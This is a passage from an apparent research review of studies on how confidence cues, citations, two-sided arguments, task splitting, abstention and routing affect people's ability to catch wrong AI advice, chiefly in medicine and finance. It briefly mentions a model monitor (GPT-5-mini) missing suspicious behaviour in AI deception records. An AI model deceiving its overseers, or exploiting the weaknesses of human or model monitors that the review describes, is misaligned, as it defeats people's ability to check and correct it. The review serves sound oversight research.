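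The strongest evidence for such displays is the 7.6-point gain (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) in Qazi and colleagues' trial of accuracy cues. Doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. However, half of the recommendations contained planted errors, so doctors might also have scored higher simply by becoming more sceptical. The trial's abstract does not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations or compare weaker and stronger doctors.

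A confidence display can be useful even if its numbers are inaccurate. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied whether people could learn to predict from an AI's stated confidence whether it was right. In one condition, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. People who have learned to read this signal in reverse can get as much information from it as from an ordinary one, but learning to do so requires feedback on when the AI was right. Without feedback, people may adopt the AI's apparent certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence on a seven-point scale was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

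### Citations

Citations could give weak evaluators the evidence they lack, since checking a source may be easier than answering the question. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians who work with skin conditions. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

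With CORA's advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply that accuracy rose from 73.4% to 89.6% where CORA was right, a gain of 16.1 points, and fell from 52.2% to 33.7% where it was wrong, a loss of 18.5 points. With effects of that size, advice raises overall accuracy if it is right more than about 53% of the time. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying it.

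The researchers then looked at cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. They split these by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

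When a citation seemed to support the answer, physicians followed 76.9% of right advice and 65.2% of wrong advice, a difference of 12 points. Otherwise they followed 34.0% of right advice and 8.0% of wrong advice, a difference of 26 points. Physicians therefore deferred much more when the answer seemed supported, with no visible improvement in telling right advice from wrong. They may even have been worse at it, but the 14-point change has a margin of error of about 27 points, because there were only 23 decisions on wrong advice with apparent support and 25 without.

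The comparison also can't show that the citations caused the deference, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The researchers told them to rate the support independently of whether they believed the answer, but people may not be able to separate the two judgments.

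In these disagreements, the citations seemed to support 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so giving more weight to supported answers was reasonable. But a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and telling the difference takes knowledge of the subject, which weaker evaluators have less of. The study doesn't show whether weaker evaluators were misled more often. Accuracy improved at every level of experience, but the researchers did not compare experience levels on wrong advice, and 48 decisions would be too few for that comparison.

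*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, reports that explanations referring to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Chanda and colleagues' results illustrate why a rise in appropriate switching has to be weighed against any rise in inappropriate switching.

### Arguments for both answers and smaller tasks

An assistant that argues for both possible answers doesn't push the evaluator towards either, but hiding which answer it prefers also removes useful information. Suppose the assistant's preferred answer would be right 90% of the time, and the evaluator can identify the better argument 70% of the time. Out of 100 cases, the evaluator gets 7 of the 10 right where the assistant would have been wrong, but only 63 of the 90 where it would have been right. That is 70% accuracy, compared with 90% from copying the assistant.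 Weak evaluators lose the most from this arrangement unless the true side is much easier to argue for.

As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published evidence that it beats open consultancy when people oversee a modern model. Xu and colleagues tried offering two suggested answers, which brought no clear improvement when the model was wrong.

Splitting a task into parts is meant to make each part easy enough for a weaker evaluator to check. *AI Watchdog* cites one study in which people could verify and steer a data analysis better when the AI divided it into goals and assumptions they could edit. It also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Splitting a task could improve discrimination if the error lies within one part, but it fails if the error is visible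 only in the whole, as when GPT-5-mini split up Xu and colleagues' deception records and missed the suspicious behaviour.

Dividing an answer into more steps also creates more chances to reject good work. An evaluator who wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will flag at least one step in 33% of correct 20-step answers (1 − 0.98²⁰). Evaluators who know less will probably raise more false alarms, so dividing answers this way could help experts but overwhelm novices.

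### Withholding advice

Withholding wrong advice is the most direct way to stop people from following it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states, who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI scored each condition separately. Clinicians judged three patients without AI and six with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either every prediction or a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong ones.

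For the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when they worked alone, 50% when they saw the wrong prediction and 55% when the AI withheld it. If they had ignored the message that the AI was withholding its prediction, they should have returned to 62%, although the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. They also failed to treat more of the conditions that needed treatment, 42% when the AI withheld its prediction compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this.

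Jabbour and colleagues also compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter.

| Group | Alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter medical training (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% |

The group with shorter training lost 18 points when predictions were wrong, and physicians lost 10. Withholding those predictions recovered 13 points for the first group and 2 for physicians, reducing their losses to 5 and 8. Taken at face value, this more than closed the gap. But the 11-point difference between the recoveries is within the margin of error, which is roughly 15 points if every decision counts as independent. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory because they had too few participants in each group.

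Skill can't easily explain the difference either, because the group with shorter training was slightly more accurate alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that these clinicians, who usually work under physicians' supervision, may be less confident in their own judgement or more used to agreeing with other people's diagnoses.

The researchers in this experiment also used the known diagnoses to decide which AI predictions to withhold, which is impossible for a deployed system. They withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were correct. Abstention did not make the clinicians better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, because the researchers had already removed the wrong ones. A deployed system can abstain from giving wrong advice only when something indicates that its prediction may be wrong.

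In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, by contrast, the AI withheld advice at random. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. One group always got advice, while the other got none on two of the middle decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

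Among the 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% when the advice was constant and 53.3% after the AI had sometimes abstained. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a decline that was not significant by itself. The gap between the groups shrank from 35 points to 15, and the interaction was significant (p = 0.016). Self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained, and the researchers suggest that constant advice wears such people out. But the lower mental demand accounted for only about two points of the 15-point rise in their acceptance.

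The experiment shows that an assistant that sometimes abstains can increase deference among confident people and reduce it among less confident people. It does not show that abstention protects either group from errors, because every recommendation was sound and following more of them could do no harm. If an assistant abstains but still makes errors, abstention could lead confident people to accept more of its errors. Participants' accuracy before seeing the advice did not predict how they responded to abstention, so the finding is about perceived rather than actual skill.

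### Routing cases

Routing goes further than abstention by deciding whether the human or the assistant handles each case. It raises accuracy only if the human is better than the assistant on the cases sent to them. If an overseer is worse on every recognisable kind of case, it is best to send them none. If this is true of both novices and experts, they will perform equally well, but only because the assistant handles every case. Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing when they tried to route questions by confidence.

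*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) studies medical models that can ask for more information about the patient before they answer or defer to a clinician. Asking may be more useful than deferring when the clinician is weak, because a test result can settle a question that neither the model nor the clinician could answer without it.

### Comparing the remedies

Answering first and cognitive forcing require evaluators to supply their own evidence against a wrong answer. Confidence displays, citations and abstention can give them outside evidence, so these measures are more promising for overseers who know less than the assistant, provided that the signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table compares the main results.

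| Measure | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% | Accuracy rose from 8% to 27% | High and low need for cognition |
| Accuracy cues (Qazi and colleagues) | Only a combined gain of 7.6 points | Only a combined gain of 7.6 points | None |
| Apparent citation support (Chanda and colleagues) | Advice followed rose from 34% to 77% | Advice followed rose from 8% to 65% | None on wrong advice |
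| Withholding wrong predictions (Jabbour and colleagues) | Advice still shown | Accuracy rose from 50% to 55% | Shorter and longer training |
| Random abstention (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*) | Acceptance rose by 15 points or fell by 5 | No wrong advice | High and low self-rated skill |

None of these studies tests whether a measure's effect on responses to right and wrong advice depends on a person's tested skill. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that could be extended to do so. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no citations. They would also need to test each person's skill beforehand on separate questions. If citations help weak evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones, those evaluators should follow supported right answers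 more often, without also following wrong answers more often when the cited passages only match the topic.
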